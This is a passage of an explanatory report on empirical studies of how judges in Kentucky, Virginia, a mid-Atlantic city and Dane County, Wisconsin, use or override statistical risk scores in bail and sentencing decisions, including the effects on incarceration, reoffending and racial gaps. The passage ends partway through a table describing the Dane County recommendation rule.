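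Differences in risk scores explain only part of the overall racial gap in lenient bail. Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3, mostly because of differences in missed court dates and in felony and violent convictions. If judges had always followed the recommendation, giving lenient bail to everyone below 14 points and no one else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get it. Judges' use of discretion widened the gap to 9.3 points.

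A racial gap in lenient bail can appear even when each judge treats Black and white defendants the same. Suppose a rural judge hears 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and a city judge hears 300 of each. Both start by giving lenient bail to 30% of each group. After the law takes effect, the rural judge raises this to 50% for both groups, and the city judge changes nothing. Across the two counties, lenient bail rises to 45% for white defendants and 35% for Black defendants, a gap of 10 points.

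Kentucky looks much like this example. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, but in a handful, more than 30% are. When Albright's analysis allowed the law's effect to differ from judge to judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants than another's responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

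The two findings largely reflect the same pattern. The gap lies mostly between places, so it disappears when Stevenson adjusts for differences between places and remains in Albright's main comparison, which leaves those differences in. The adjustment makes sense for testing whether a judge was harder on the Black defendants in front of her, but not for testing whether the law helped Black Kentuckians as much as white ones, because it removes most of the gap that the second question is about.

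The evidence about individual judges is not entirely consistent. Albright's first draft, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), reported that judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones (discussed in the Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*). In the 2024 version, the remaining difference within judges' own caseloads is about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

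It is also unclear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less protection from political criticism in racially mixed places, where lenient reforms may attract more scrutiny. But those places differ in other ways. Albright tried to account for judges' experience, race and gender, whether they had faced an opponent at the last election, how often the people they released got into trouble, and local crime rates. The estimated relationship stayed about as large but lost statistical significance once the analysis included whether the county was rural. City judges may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race, which would have had the same effect on Black defendants.

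## Virginia: risk scores in felony sentencing

Kentucky's scores and recommendations were for bail decisions. At sentencing, judges also consider punishment, so a judge may override a recommendation even when she agrees with the risk score behind it. Virginia has used risk scores in felony sentencing statewide since the early 2000s, and the results there suggest that many overrides have little to do with forecasting.

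### Two tools with opposite aims

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To make room in prison, legislators wanted to keep some nonviolent offenders out. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), they asked the new commission to study whether a statistical tool could pick out the safest 25% of drug and property offenders bound for jail or prison. After a pilot, courts statewide began using the tool in July 2002.

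Virginia's risk score covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who have no violent record and for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. The version courts used until 2013 based its points on the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status, and the total was meant to predict a new felony conviction within three years. Daniel, the invented 21-year-old, would have received 13 points for being under 30, more than the 9 points for having been locked up five or more times as an adult.

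A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheets. The cover page shows the judge the sentence range from the guidelines and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the score is below a cutoff. The alternative can be probation, or a jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison for more than a year. The score itself appears only on the later pages, in points, with no estimate of the chance of a new crime.

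The second tool, for people convicted of rape or sexual assault, dates from July 2001 and could officially only make sentences longer. It has three score cutoffs, which raise the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%. A range of 5 to 10 years would become 5 to 15, 5 to 20 or 5 to 40 years, so the judge could still choose 5.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines both tools. Some of the figures below come from its *Online Appendix* (2023), and others appear only in a 2019 draft with the same title. About nine in ten felony cases ended in a guilty plea, often with a sentence that the prosecutor had helped to negotiate, so prosecutors account for part of what looks like judges' response to the scores.

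### The effect of a tick

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores were just below the cutoff with those just above it, much as Albright compared Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points. The two groups were similar in age, race, recent convictions and the sentence the guidelines recommended, so any jump in sentences at the cutoff should be due to the tick. In the 2019 draft, defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the appendix, the gap in sentence length is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months. Because the two groups posed almost the same risk, the gap shows that courts responded to the tick, but not that they learned anything useful from it.

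Courts also overrode most of the ticks. They gave an alternative sentence to 44% of defendants with a tick, compared with 16% of those without one.

Stevenson and Doleac compared cases before and after Virginia introduced the tool, because a comparison at the cutoff can't show whether sentencing changed overall. Their comparison group was felony defendants who were not eligible for a score, just as Albright's first design used high-risk defendants. If the incarceration rate rose by 2 percentage points for ineligible defendants and fell by 2 for eligible ones, the estimated effect would be a drop of 4 percentage points.

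These are the results from the draft for both tools:

| | Nonviolent tool | Sex offender tool |
|---|---|---|
| Official purpose | Fewer and shorter terms for low scores | Longer terms for high scores |
| Incarceration just above the cutoff, compared with just below | +6 points | +6 points |
| Sentence length just above the cutoff, compared with just below | +23% | +34% |
| Change in incarceration after the tool arrived | None detected | −5 points (rape only) |
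| Change in sentence length after the tool arrived | None detected | −24% (rape only) |

The nonviolent tool did not do what the legislature wanted. The estimates in the appendix, which covers 64,675 cases, are increases of 1 percentage point in incarceration and 0.2 months in the average sentence, neither distinguishable from zero.

A tick could reduce incarceration at the cutoff without reducing it overall if judges also treated the lack of a tick as advice to jail. Suppose 40 of 100 eligible defendants get a tick. If judges jail three fewer of those 40 but three more of the other 60, the total stays the same. The draft found a shift of this kind across the range of scores. After Virginia adopted the tool, sentences grew by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and shrank by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

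Virginia's policy did not recommend harsher treatment for people without a tick. In Kentucky, the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and judges treated them no more harshly after the recommendations for other defendants began. One possible reason for the difference is that most Kentucky judges already knew the risk levels, while a missing tick gave Virginia judges new information.

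Stevenson and Doleac simulated a policy in which judges followed every recommendation to divert a defendant from jail or prison, and the incarceration rate fell by 19 percentage points. In a version where those who had been facing prison still got a year in jail, it fell by 7 points.

### No detectable gain in safety

Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety, although crime should have fallen if courts jailed the same number of people but chose riskier ones. In their appendix, the share of defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.9). Within three years of release, the share rose by a statistically significant 1.6 points, but new felony charges showed no clear change over either period.

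The interval is narrow enough to rule out a large benefit. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, crime by released defendants in New York fell by up to a quarter. At least 12% of Virginia's eligible defendants had a new felony conviction within three years, so a drop of a quarter, or about 3 points, would have been obvious.

The changes in sentences were so modest that they could have produced only a small benefit, which could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose that 20% of the riskiest fifth of defendants and 6% of the safest fifth would be convicted of a new felony over three years at liberty. Given an average sentence of 11 months, the changes amounted to about 1.1 more months for the riskiest fifth and 0.8 fewer for the safest. Keeping the riskiest fifth locked up for another 1.1 months out of 36 would prevent about 0.6 convictions per 100 people in that group, and releasing the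 safest fifth earlier would add about 0.1 per 100 in theirs. Averaged over all defendants, the share convicted would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if judges followed the scores closely.

The draft's results don't suggest that prison made people more likely to reoffend, an effect that could have cancelled out the benefit of jailing riskier people. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were jailed more often and for longer, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. That drop is surprisingly large given that only about 6 more people in 100 were jailed, so its size is doubtful.

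A more convincing explanation is that the score does not rank these defendants very well. Its AUC was 0.579, compared with 0.67 for the model in Green and Chen's first experiment. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model that used many more facts, including exact age and race, but its AUC was only 0.591. They point out that the defendants had all committed similar kinds of crime and none had a violent record, which makes them harder to rank by risk.

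Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) is more favourable. It describes a study by the management scientist Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. A recommendation increased low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These results cover only people who got a recommendation, so they are compatible with a finding of no overall change.

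Ho also concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. When judges followed a recommendation for an alternative sentence, about 14% of offenders reoffended, compared with about 26% when judges overrode it and chose incarceration. But judges may have used private information to identify the riskier people among those with low scores. If so, the gap would be evidence that they overrode the right recommendations.

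### Youth as a reason for mercy

The scoring rules counted against young defendants. Those under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely to be recommended for an alternative to jail or prison than older defendants with the same guideline sentence. After the tool was introduced, their incarceration rate rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12%.

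Judges prevented a much larger increase in the incarceration rate of young defendants. According to the draft's estimate, it would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for older defendants if judges had followed every recommendation. In the appendix, the figure is between 8 and 16 points, depending on what counts as following a recommendation. Among defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did.

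Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges failed to notice that young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the grounds that young people are more impulsive, less to blame and likely to grow out of crime. Every state has a separate justice system for minors. Sentencing only to lock up the people most likely to commit crimes would fill prisons with teenagers and people in their early twenties, which few judges want.

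This is the omitted payoff problem again, since researchers see the decision but not the aims behind it. Suppose a judge sentences a 20-year-old with a 35% chance of reoffending and a 40-year-old with a 30% chance. She knows both figures, but she jails only the older man because she thinks the younger one is less to blame. Her decisions would look like a forecasting mistake, even though she would have learned nothing from a risk score.

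Two other findings support this reading. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people than their scores would suggest. Unemployment raised the score, but a judge may feel sorry for someone who stole because he had no work. And in the draft, overrides were unrelated to the risk that Stevenson and Doleac's own model predicted, as they would be if judges were overriding for reasons other than risk. (That model used much of the same information as the official score, so it would have missed most of what judges learned in court.)

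Among the judges who responded most to the tool, incarceration of young defendants rose by about the same amount as in the state as a whole. If leniency towards the young were a forecasting mistake, these judges should have corrected it more than others did. They seem to have accepted the tool's advice in general but rejected it for young defendants.

This doesn't prove that judges forecast well. Nobody asked them how likely each defendant was to reoffend, so some may have underestimated the risk that young people pose as well as feeling merciful towards them. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the bail simulations overstated judges' errors because bail judges are also reluctant to jail the young, although bail law, unlike sentencing law, arguably allows only one goal. But leniency towards the young could not have caused the failures Rambachan found in his test of New York judges, because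 he compared defendants within the same age group.

### What judges said about the tool

Mercy is not the only reason for overriding a recommendation. The law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, whose work Stevenson and Doleac cite, studied both sentencing records and judges' opinions. (Monahan was also one of the authors of the experiment with the labourer and the technician.)

In the year to June 2016, 3,396 offenders scored as low risk on the nonviolent tool, and 1,433 of them (42%) got an alternative sentence. Individual judges' rates ranged from 7% to 85%. Almost half of all eligible offenders who got an alternative sentence, a group that includes some with higher scores, still spent time in jail, so the official rate overstates how many people avoided incarceration.

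Garrett and Monahan then sent a survey to all 161 of the state's circuit judges, who handle felony cases, and 85 replied. These were their main answers:

| Judges' answers | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Sentences for drug and property crimes should depend partly on the risk of a new crime | 8 in 10 |
| Familiar or very familiar with the tool | 8 in 10 |
| Always or almost always consider its results | Half |
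| Rely mainly on their own experience | 4 in 10 |
| Local alternatives to incarceration are less than adequate | 7 in 10 |
| More alternatives would change their sentences | 3 in 4 |

Most of these judges accepted that risk should count. Some rejected the score, including one who remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." But the most common complaint was about the options available once an offender had been scored. A judge may agree that an offender is low risk and needs drug treatment, then send him to jail because the county has no treatment programme. A more accurate score would not change that decision, because it stems from the lack of treatment rather than a different view of the offender's risk or what he deserves.

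Sentencing records partly support this explanation. Judges used alternatives more often in areas with more mental health and drug treatment. But those areas may differ in other ways, and judges may be more comfortable blaming a shortage of programmes than admitting that they ignore the tool. The most common alternative was supervised probation, which doesn't always require a place in a treatment programme.

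Judges could also override a recommendation for an alternative sentence without giving a reason, since the original guideline sentence still counted as complying with the guidelines. Six in ten judges thought that requiring a written reason would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed such a rule, and some complained of extra paperwork. Kentucky's experience suggests that requiring a brief reason does little to stop judges from overriding recommendations.

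As in Kentucky, the effect faded. In the draft, the jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and usually too small to distinguish from zero after that. The share of low-risk defendants who got an alternative fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have found the tool unhelpful, or the effects of the training and attention at its launch may have worn off.

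### Race

The nonviolent tool does not use race, but white defendants were 11 points more likely to get a tick than Black defendants for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence. Prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. Employment and marital status have nothing to do with guilt, and the commission later removed such factors from the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities when it did so.

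Statewide, they found no evidence that introducing the tool had widened the racial gap in sentences either, but the draft's estimates were too imprecise to rule out a 12% relative increase in sentence length for Black defendants. One reason the gap may not have grown is that it was already wide. The scores favoured white defendants, but judges had already been favouring them without the scores. For young people, by contrast, following the scores would have meant much harsher treatment than judges had been giving.

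The results were different in the courts that seemed to use the tool most. Stevenson and Doleac measured the jump in incarceration at the cutoff for each judge and took the half with the larger jumps. In these courts, sentences for Black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants after the tool arrived. Their relative incarceration rate rose by about 4 percentage points, which was not significant at the 5% level. Part of the increase came from the scores, and part from judges who were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

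This finding is concerning but tentative. Each judge had so few cases that chance partly determined who counted as responsive, and responsive judges may differ from others in ways unrelated to the tool. Stevenson and Doleac call the analysis exploratory.

The evidence is stronger that judges treated Black defendants differently from others with the same score. In the appendix, Black defendants got sentences about 13% longer than others with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Adding a second risk estimate that takes race into account barely changed this gap, so it is unlikely to reflect a higher risk that the official score missed. Tulane University reports that judges in Ho's study also declined to follow recommendations for alternatives more often when the defendant was Black, and that Black offenders got jail terms averaging a month longer than similar offenders. In the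 draft, the racial difference in the use of alternatives was significant only among defendants not recommended for one, so the two studies differ on where judges' discretion did the most harm.

### Why sentences for rape fell

The sex offender tool's only official effect was to permit longer sentences, and people just above the first cutoff did get them. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about a quarter after the tool was introduced, so judges must have shortened sentences for low-scoring offenders by more than they lengthened them for high-scoring ones.

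*The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) adds that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. For sexual assault, but not for rape, a higher score also raised the bottom of the guideline range, so a judge who wanted to be lenient had to depart from the guidelines and give a written reason.

That explains why the two crimes diverged but not why sentences for rape went down. Stevenson and Doleac favor the explanation that a low score gives a judge political cover. A judge who is lenient with a rapist puts her career at serious risk, because he may attack someone else and Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint her. If he does, she can point to the low score as a second opinion. Several judges suggested this idea in interviews. Stevenson and Doleac call it the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an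 offender whose case featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. It resembles Albright's account of Kentucky, except that in Virginia nobody had recommended leniency, so the low score would have had to provide the cover by itself.

A simpler possibility is that judges learned from the scores that many of these offenders were less dangerous than they had assumed. Stevenson and Doleac find this less convincing, because the worksheets only rank offenders and give no probability of a new crime. But a judge can still learn from a ranking. If she had regarded every rapist as highly dangerous, she might conclude from three empty boxes on the cover page that a particular defendant was not, and shorten his sentence without any thought of her career.

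If judges learned something about risk, their forecasts may have improved, whereas political cover would have made them more lenient without changing their forecasts. Later crimes could help show whether the offenders who got shorter sentences were safer, but Stevenson and Doleac did not attempt that comparison. Only 2% of sex offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing, at least partly because so many were still in prison.

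## A mid-Atlantic city: judges' overrides compared with the algorithm

In Virginia, judges could override a recommendation out of mercy, so it is hard to tell from their overrides how well they predict. Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city have less room for mercy, because the law there lets them consider only facts about a defendant that are relevant to the risk of pretrial misconduct. An override should therefore mean that the judge either disagrees with the score about this defendant or wants to release more or fewer people in general.

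In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) conclude that about 90% of the city's judges chose whom to release less accurately than the score alone would have. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same share. Every judge in the study saw the score, so the study can't show whether the judges would have done even worse without it.

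### What the judge sees

The city began giving judges risk scores in the mid-2000s, earlier than most places. The study covers the period from October 16, 2016, when a new version of the tool came into use, to March 16, 2020, when the pandemic stopped the interviews the tool required. After exclusions, it includes 37,855 cases and 62 judges.

For each defendant, the judge gets a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The recommendation is to detain whenever the new-arrest score is 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Otherwise, the recommendation is to release, with or without regular check-ins. If this tool gave Daniel the same scores as the PSA did, a 4 for missing court and a 5 for a new arrest, the recommendation would be to release him with in-person check-ins.

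The report also lists the facts used to calculate the scores, such as the number of prior arrests, and some that the scores do not use, including race, gender, address and details of the charge. A pretrial officer can add a concern, such as a threat to a witness, and advise the judge to depart from the recommendation. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. The defendant appears by video from the jail, and the prosecutor almost never attends. Angelova and colleagues had copies of the reports, so they could see most of what the judges knew.

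Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They did pay attention to the recommendations, since the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

These figures depend on who got out of jail, not on what the judge ordered. Suppose a judge sets the same money bail for two men whom the tool recommends releasing. If one pays and goes home while the other can't pay and stays in jail, only the second case counts as an override. Money bail also accounts for most of the apparent leniency towards high-risk defendants. Of those who got out despite a recommendation to detain, 82% did so on money bail, and some of the judges who set it may have expected them to stay in jail.

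### Separating skill from leniency

The central measure is a subtraction:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. The second term refers to a rule that releases defendants in order of their scores, lowest risk first, until it has released the same share as the judge.

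The new-arrest score from 1 to 6 is a simplified version of a more detailed one, which runs from 0 to 30 points. These are some of the estimates for a rule based on the detailed score alone:

| Whom the rule releases | Release rate | Estimated misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 points | 69.4% | 11.5% |
| Up to 18 points (the recommended cutoff) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Up to 20 points | 92.1% | 14.2% |
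| Everybody | 100% | 14.7% |

Suppose a judge agrees with the score's ranking of defendants by risk but thinks the city detains too many people. She releases everyone with up to 20 points, overriding the recommendation for all those with 19 or 20. Her misconduct rate is 14.2%, compared with 13.8% at the recommended cutoff. Releasing the same share of defendants by score alone would also give a rate of 14.2%, so her difference is zero. She predicts misconduct as well as the score does, although she is more lenient than the policy.

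A second judge releases 84.5% of defendants, exactly as many as the policy recommends, but 16.2% of those she releases get into trouble, 2.4 points more than under the policy. Because the number released is the same, each extra person who gets into trouble was released in place of someone who would not have. She therefore makes more false negatives and more false positives than the policy would. A judge who used private information well would have a lower rate of trouble than the policy.

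### Estimating the outcomes nobody saw

Angelova and colleagues could calculate the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released, but they had to estimate the rate for the score, because following the score would have meant releasing some people whom judges detained. They based the estimate on differences between judges. The court runs day and night with about 60 judges in rotation, so a defendant's judge depends on who is on duty. Among people arrested at the same time and place, assignment is close to random, so the judges see similar defendants. Yet their release rates range from just above 70% to over 95%.

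If one judge released everybody with up to 18 points, the recorded outcomes would give the misconduct rate under a rule that releases that whole group. Some judges came close, especially at low scores. Where none did, Angelova and colleagues drew a straight line through the judges' results and extended it. Suppose judges who release 80% of a group have a misconduct rate of 17%, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 16%. The line through those two points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, so 15% is the estimate for the whole group. They repeated this for nine cutoffs and filled in the release rates between them.

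The result depends heavily on this extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0%, if all the detained people would have gotten into trouble, to 98%, if none of them would have. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious version, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and allowing for every possibility beyond that point. The share was then between 87% and 90%. Some judges release nearly everyone, so the length of the extrapolation isn't the main worry.

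A bigger worry is the assumption that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, point out that the assumption fails if judges make other decisions that affect what defendants do. Judges in this city can order supervision or drug treatment. If the lenient judges did so more often, and it worked, their defendants would have lower misconduct rates for that reason. The line would then end too low, making the score look better than it is.

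A rough calculation gives some reason for concern, because it suggests that the defendants judges detained were safer than the ones they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% got into trouble, which is about 13.2 people for every 100 defendants. If judges had released everybody, an estimated 14.7 per 100 would have gotten into trouble. The 17 people they detained would therefore have added only 1.5, a misconduct rate of about 9%. Detaining the safer defendants would be a surprising mistake, since judges detained people with high scores much more often than others. But the estimate of 14.7 could easily be off by 2 points, which would put the rate for detained people anywhere from zero to about 20%.

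Kolesár and colleagues found a more expected pattern in New York City. They calculated the highest and lowest results compatible with the records, rather than extrapolating from a line. Even so, their limits suggest that if New York judges released everyone, the newly released people would have a higher misconduct rate than those the judges were already releasing.

### Most judges did worse than the score

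At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the score (standard error 0.5), a gap equal to about 15% of the average misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the score instead of the judges' decisions would prevent about 300 missed court dates and new offences a year without jailing more people. Unlike the New York judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues studied, these judges saw the score, but they still did worse than it. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone did worse than the judge.

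In the raw results, 47 of the 62 judges (76%) did worse than the algorithm. With about 600 cases per judge, luck makes some judges look better or worse than they are. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this with a method that assumes judges' true differences follow a bell curve. Because the average judge did much worse than the algorithm, many of those who looked slightly better than it had probably been lucky. After the correction, the share who did worse was 90% (standard error 6).

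The other 10% would be about six judges. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six with confidence, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would have trouble choosing them. Still, performance persisted to some extent. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, when the first half of their cases predicted that one judge would do 1 point worse than another, that judge did 0.69 points worse on average in the second half.

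Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a lottery that releases the same number of people at random. The lottery's misconduct rate among those released would be 14.7% at any release rate, and they estimate that 69% of judges did worse than that. They add that releasing everyone would have given a lower misconduct rate than the judges achieved, although the number of incidents would have risen from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants.

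The comparison with a lottery is much less certain than the comparison with the score. Its standard error is 14 points, so the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. It also depends heavily on the estimate for releasing everybody, which implied that jailed defendants were oddly safe. Money bail also makes release depend on wealth, so a judge who correctly identifies a dangerous defendant and sets a high bail gets a bad result if the defendant can pay.

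The score was not an especially strong benchmark. Angelova and colleagues built a machine-learning model from the same facts, in the style of Kleinberg and colleagues. Its misconduct rate was 0.4 points lower than the score's, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge with other aims could do worse than the score without predicting badly. She might care mainly about violence and little about missed court dates. Or she might be lenient with young defendants, as Virginia's judges were, even though bail law doesn't allow it.

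To test the first possibility, Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct. A judge who cared only about violence should do well when violent arrests are the only outcome that counts. To test the second, they compared judges with the score within groups of similar defendants. Sympathy for the young could make a judge look inaccurate overall. But among defendants aged 25 or younger, she would have no reason to prefer a riskier person to a safer one, so her bad result should disappear. These are the shares of judges who did worse than the score and worse than a lottery:

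| What counts, or who | Worse than the score | Worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| All misconduct, all defendants | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| White defendants | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |
| Aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Aged 26 or older | 90% | 82% |
| Felony charge | 78% | 14% |
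| No felony charge | 81% | 80% |

The shares in the middle column vary little. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, the share was 91%. Whichever type of misconduct the judges most wanted to prevent, following the score would have prevented more of it at the same release rate. Sympathy for young people can't explain the result either, nor can a general tendency to be harsher on people charged with felonies.

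These tests handle one trait at a time, so a preference they leave out could still look like poor forecasting, as it could in Rambachan's test of New York judges. But that preference would have to be common and strong to explain the results for most of the judges in every row.

The last column varies so much that it is hard to draw a general conclusion from it. In felony cases, only 14% of judges did worse than a lottery, so most judges seem to have been able to pick out risky defendants to some extent when the charges were serious. The overall figure of 69% also changed with the method, rising to 92% when the line through the judges' results was allowed to bend and falling to 41% without the adjustment for when each judge was on duty. In those two versions, about 98% and 97% of judges did worse than the score.

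### What set the better judges apart

To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into a high-skill group of 19 and a low-skill group of 43. They classed a judge as high-skill if there was more than a 10% chance that she did better than the score, so the group is much larger than the estimated six judges who actually did better. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the score's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. Both gaps are probably exaggerated, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges and to measure how well each group did.

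The two groups overrode recommendations about equally often. Experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no significant difference. Former police officers, however, were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group. Their defendants' misconduct rates also exceeded the score's by about 2.5 points more than other judges' did, and this difference remained after adjusting for the other characteristics. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but they did not test this.

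The two groups also responded similarly to the facts behind the score. For example, both were less likely to release people who were already on probation or parole than others with the same score, and by similar amounts. Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from these facts, and estimated what would have happened if the judges had always decided as the model predicted. Either group would have done slightly worse than the score. In reality, the high-skill judges did better than this estimate and the low-skill judges did worse. Angelova and colleagues infer that the difference lies in private information, which the first group used well and the second used badly.

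The reports contain some direct evidence for this. Low-skill judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, although such an address is a weak predictor of risk. For high-skill judges, the difference was 3 points. High-skill judges were more cautious about people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that does predict misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this evidence suggestive because the number of judges is small.

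Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, so if private information explains the gap, the facts in the report should account for a good part of it, but they account for very little. Of the low-skill judges' 3.5-point shortfall, the model could explain 0.7 points with the facts used by the score, and 1.0 with the other facts that Angelova and colleagues took from the reports. For the high-skill judges, adding those facts explained almost nothing. The rest could be skilful reading of details that the researchers did not code, such as the exact description of the charge, but it could also be luck or something other than prediction.

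One candidate is what judges ordered besides release. Compared with low-skill judges dealing with defendants who had the same score, high-skill judges were:

| Order | Difference in use by high-skill judges |
|---|---|
| Money bail | −9.9 points |
| Supervision before trial | +12.8 points |
| Drug or alcohol treatment | +9.3 points |
| No contact with the victim | +7.2 points |
| Mental health treatment | +1.3 points (not significant) |

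Angelova and colleagues treat these choices as another use of private information, since a judge has to work out what a defendant needs or can afford. To set bail that a safe defendant can pay and a dangerous one can't, she has to guess at their finances, which the report does not cover. But if supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges may have had better results because they prevented misconduct, not because they were better at predicting it. The study can't separate these explanations, which matters to a court deciding whether to train its judges in forecasting or pay for more treatment.

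The clearest example of judges using information badly is their reaction to a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony, such as murder or rape, while awaiting trial for something else. These cases are rare, another judge had usually released the defendant, and the arrest gives the judge almost no information about the next person on her list. Yet over the four shifts after hearing such a case, judges' release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower than it otherwise would have been, before returning to normal. The rate fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white defendants, and most of the drop was among people whom the tool recommended releasing.

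Low-skill judges accounted for the drop. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points, while that of high-skill judges hardly moved, though the difference between the groups is not quite significant (p = 0.064). A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the organisation that issued the working paper, puts the low-skill judges' lowest point at about 12 points below normal, two shifts after the case. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably change, as one would expect if judges were reacting to the news and not to anything about the defendants. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real improvement, however. (Judges also become harsher towards high-risk defendants just before an election, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024).)

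High-skill judges also seemed to be fairer. Angelova and colleagues compared the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble, and estimated that about two-thirds of judges had a wider racial gap than the score alone would have produced. Judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group. But when the researchers measured accuracy by each judge's difference from the score instead of by group, they found no relationship between accuracy and the racial gap, so the link may come from where they divided the two groups.

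Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what they considered when deciding whether to set money bail, and 28 answered. High-skill judges reported giving less weight to race than the other judges did, and more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. Both groups reported giving similar weight to the facts already in the score. With so few judges, these differences are only just distinguishable from chance, and a judge who relies on a defendant's race may not say so in a survey.

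## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomized trial of showing the score

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, which includes Madison, showed judges a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in about half of cases, chosen at random. In the mid-Atlantic city, every judge saw a score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, say the Dane County study is, to their knowledge, the first randomized trial of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions.

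County officials wanted a statistical tool but worried that it might have mixed or unfair results, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). They asked the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School to help them test it.

### How the trial worked

A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, the commissioner (the judicial officer who holds first hearings), the prosecutor and the defence lawyer got a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. None of them got the printout in odd-numbered cases.

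*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings that usually took three to seven minutes, with the defendant in the room and lawyers for both sides speaking. The commissioner had read the police account and often heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the county, so he had much more private information than Kentucky's judges got over the telephone. He then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without depositing any money. Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount needed to bring the defendant back to court, and in practice the commissioner thought mainly about whether the defendant would miss the next hearing.

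At about the same time, the county also shortened the wait for a first hearing, began sending text message reminders and often used citations in place of arrests. Because the trial was randomized, these changes affected both groups of cases alike. A before-and-after comparison like Stevenson's in Kentucky would have mixed their effects with the score's.

The recommendation came from a local rule, which Imai and colleagues summarize in three steps:

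| Scores | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both scores 4 or lower, no violence flag | Signature bond |
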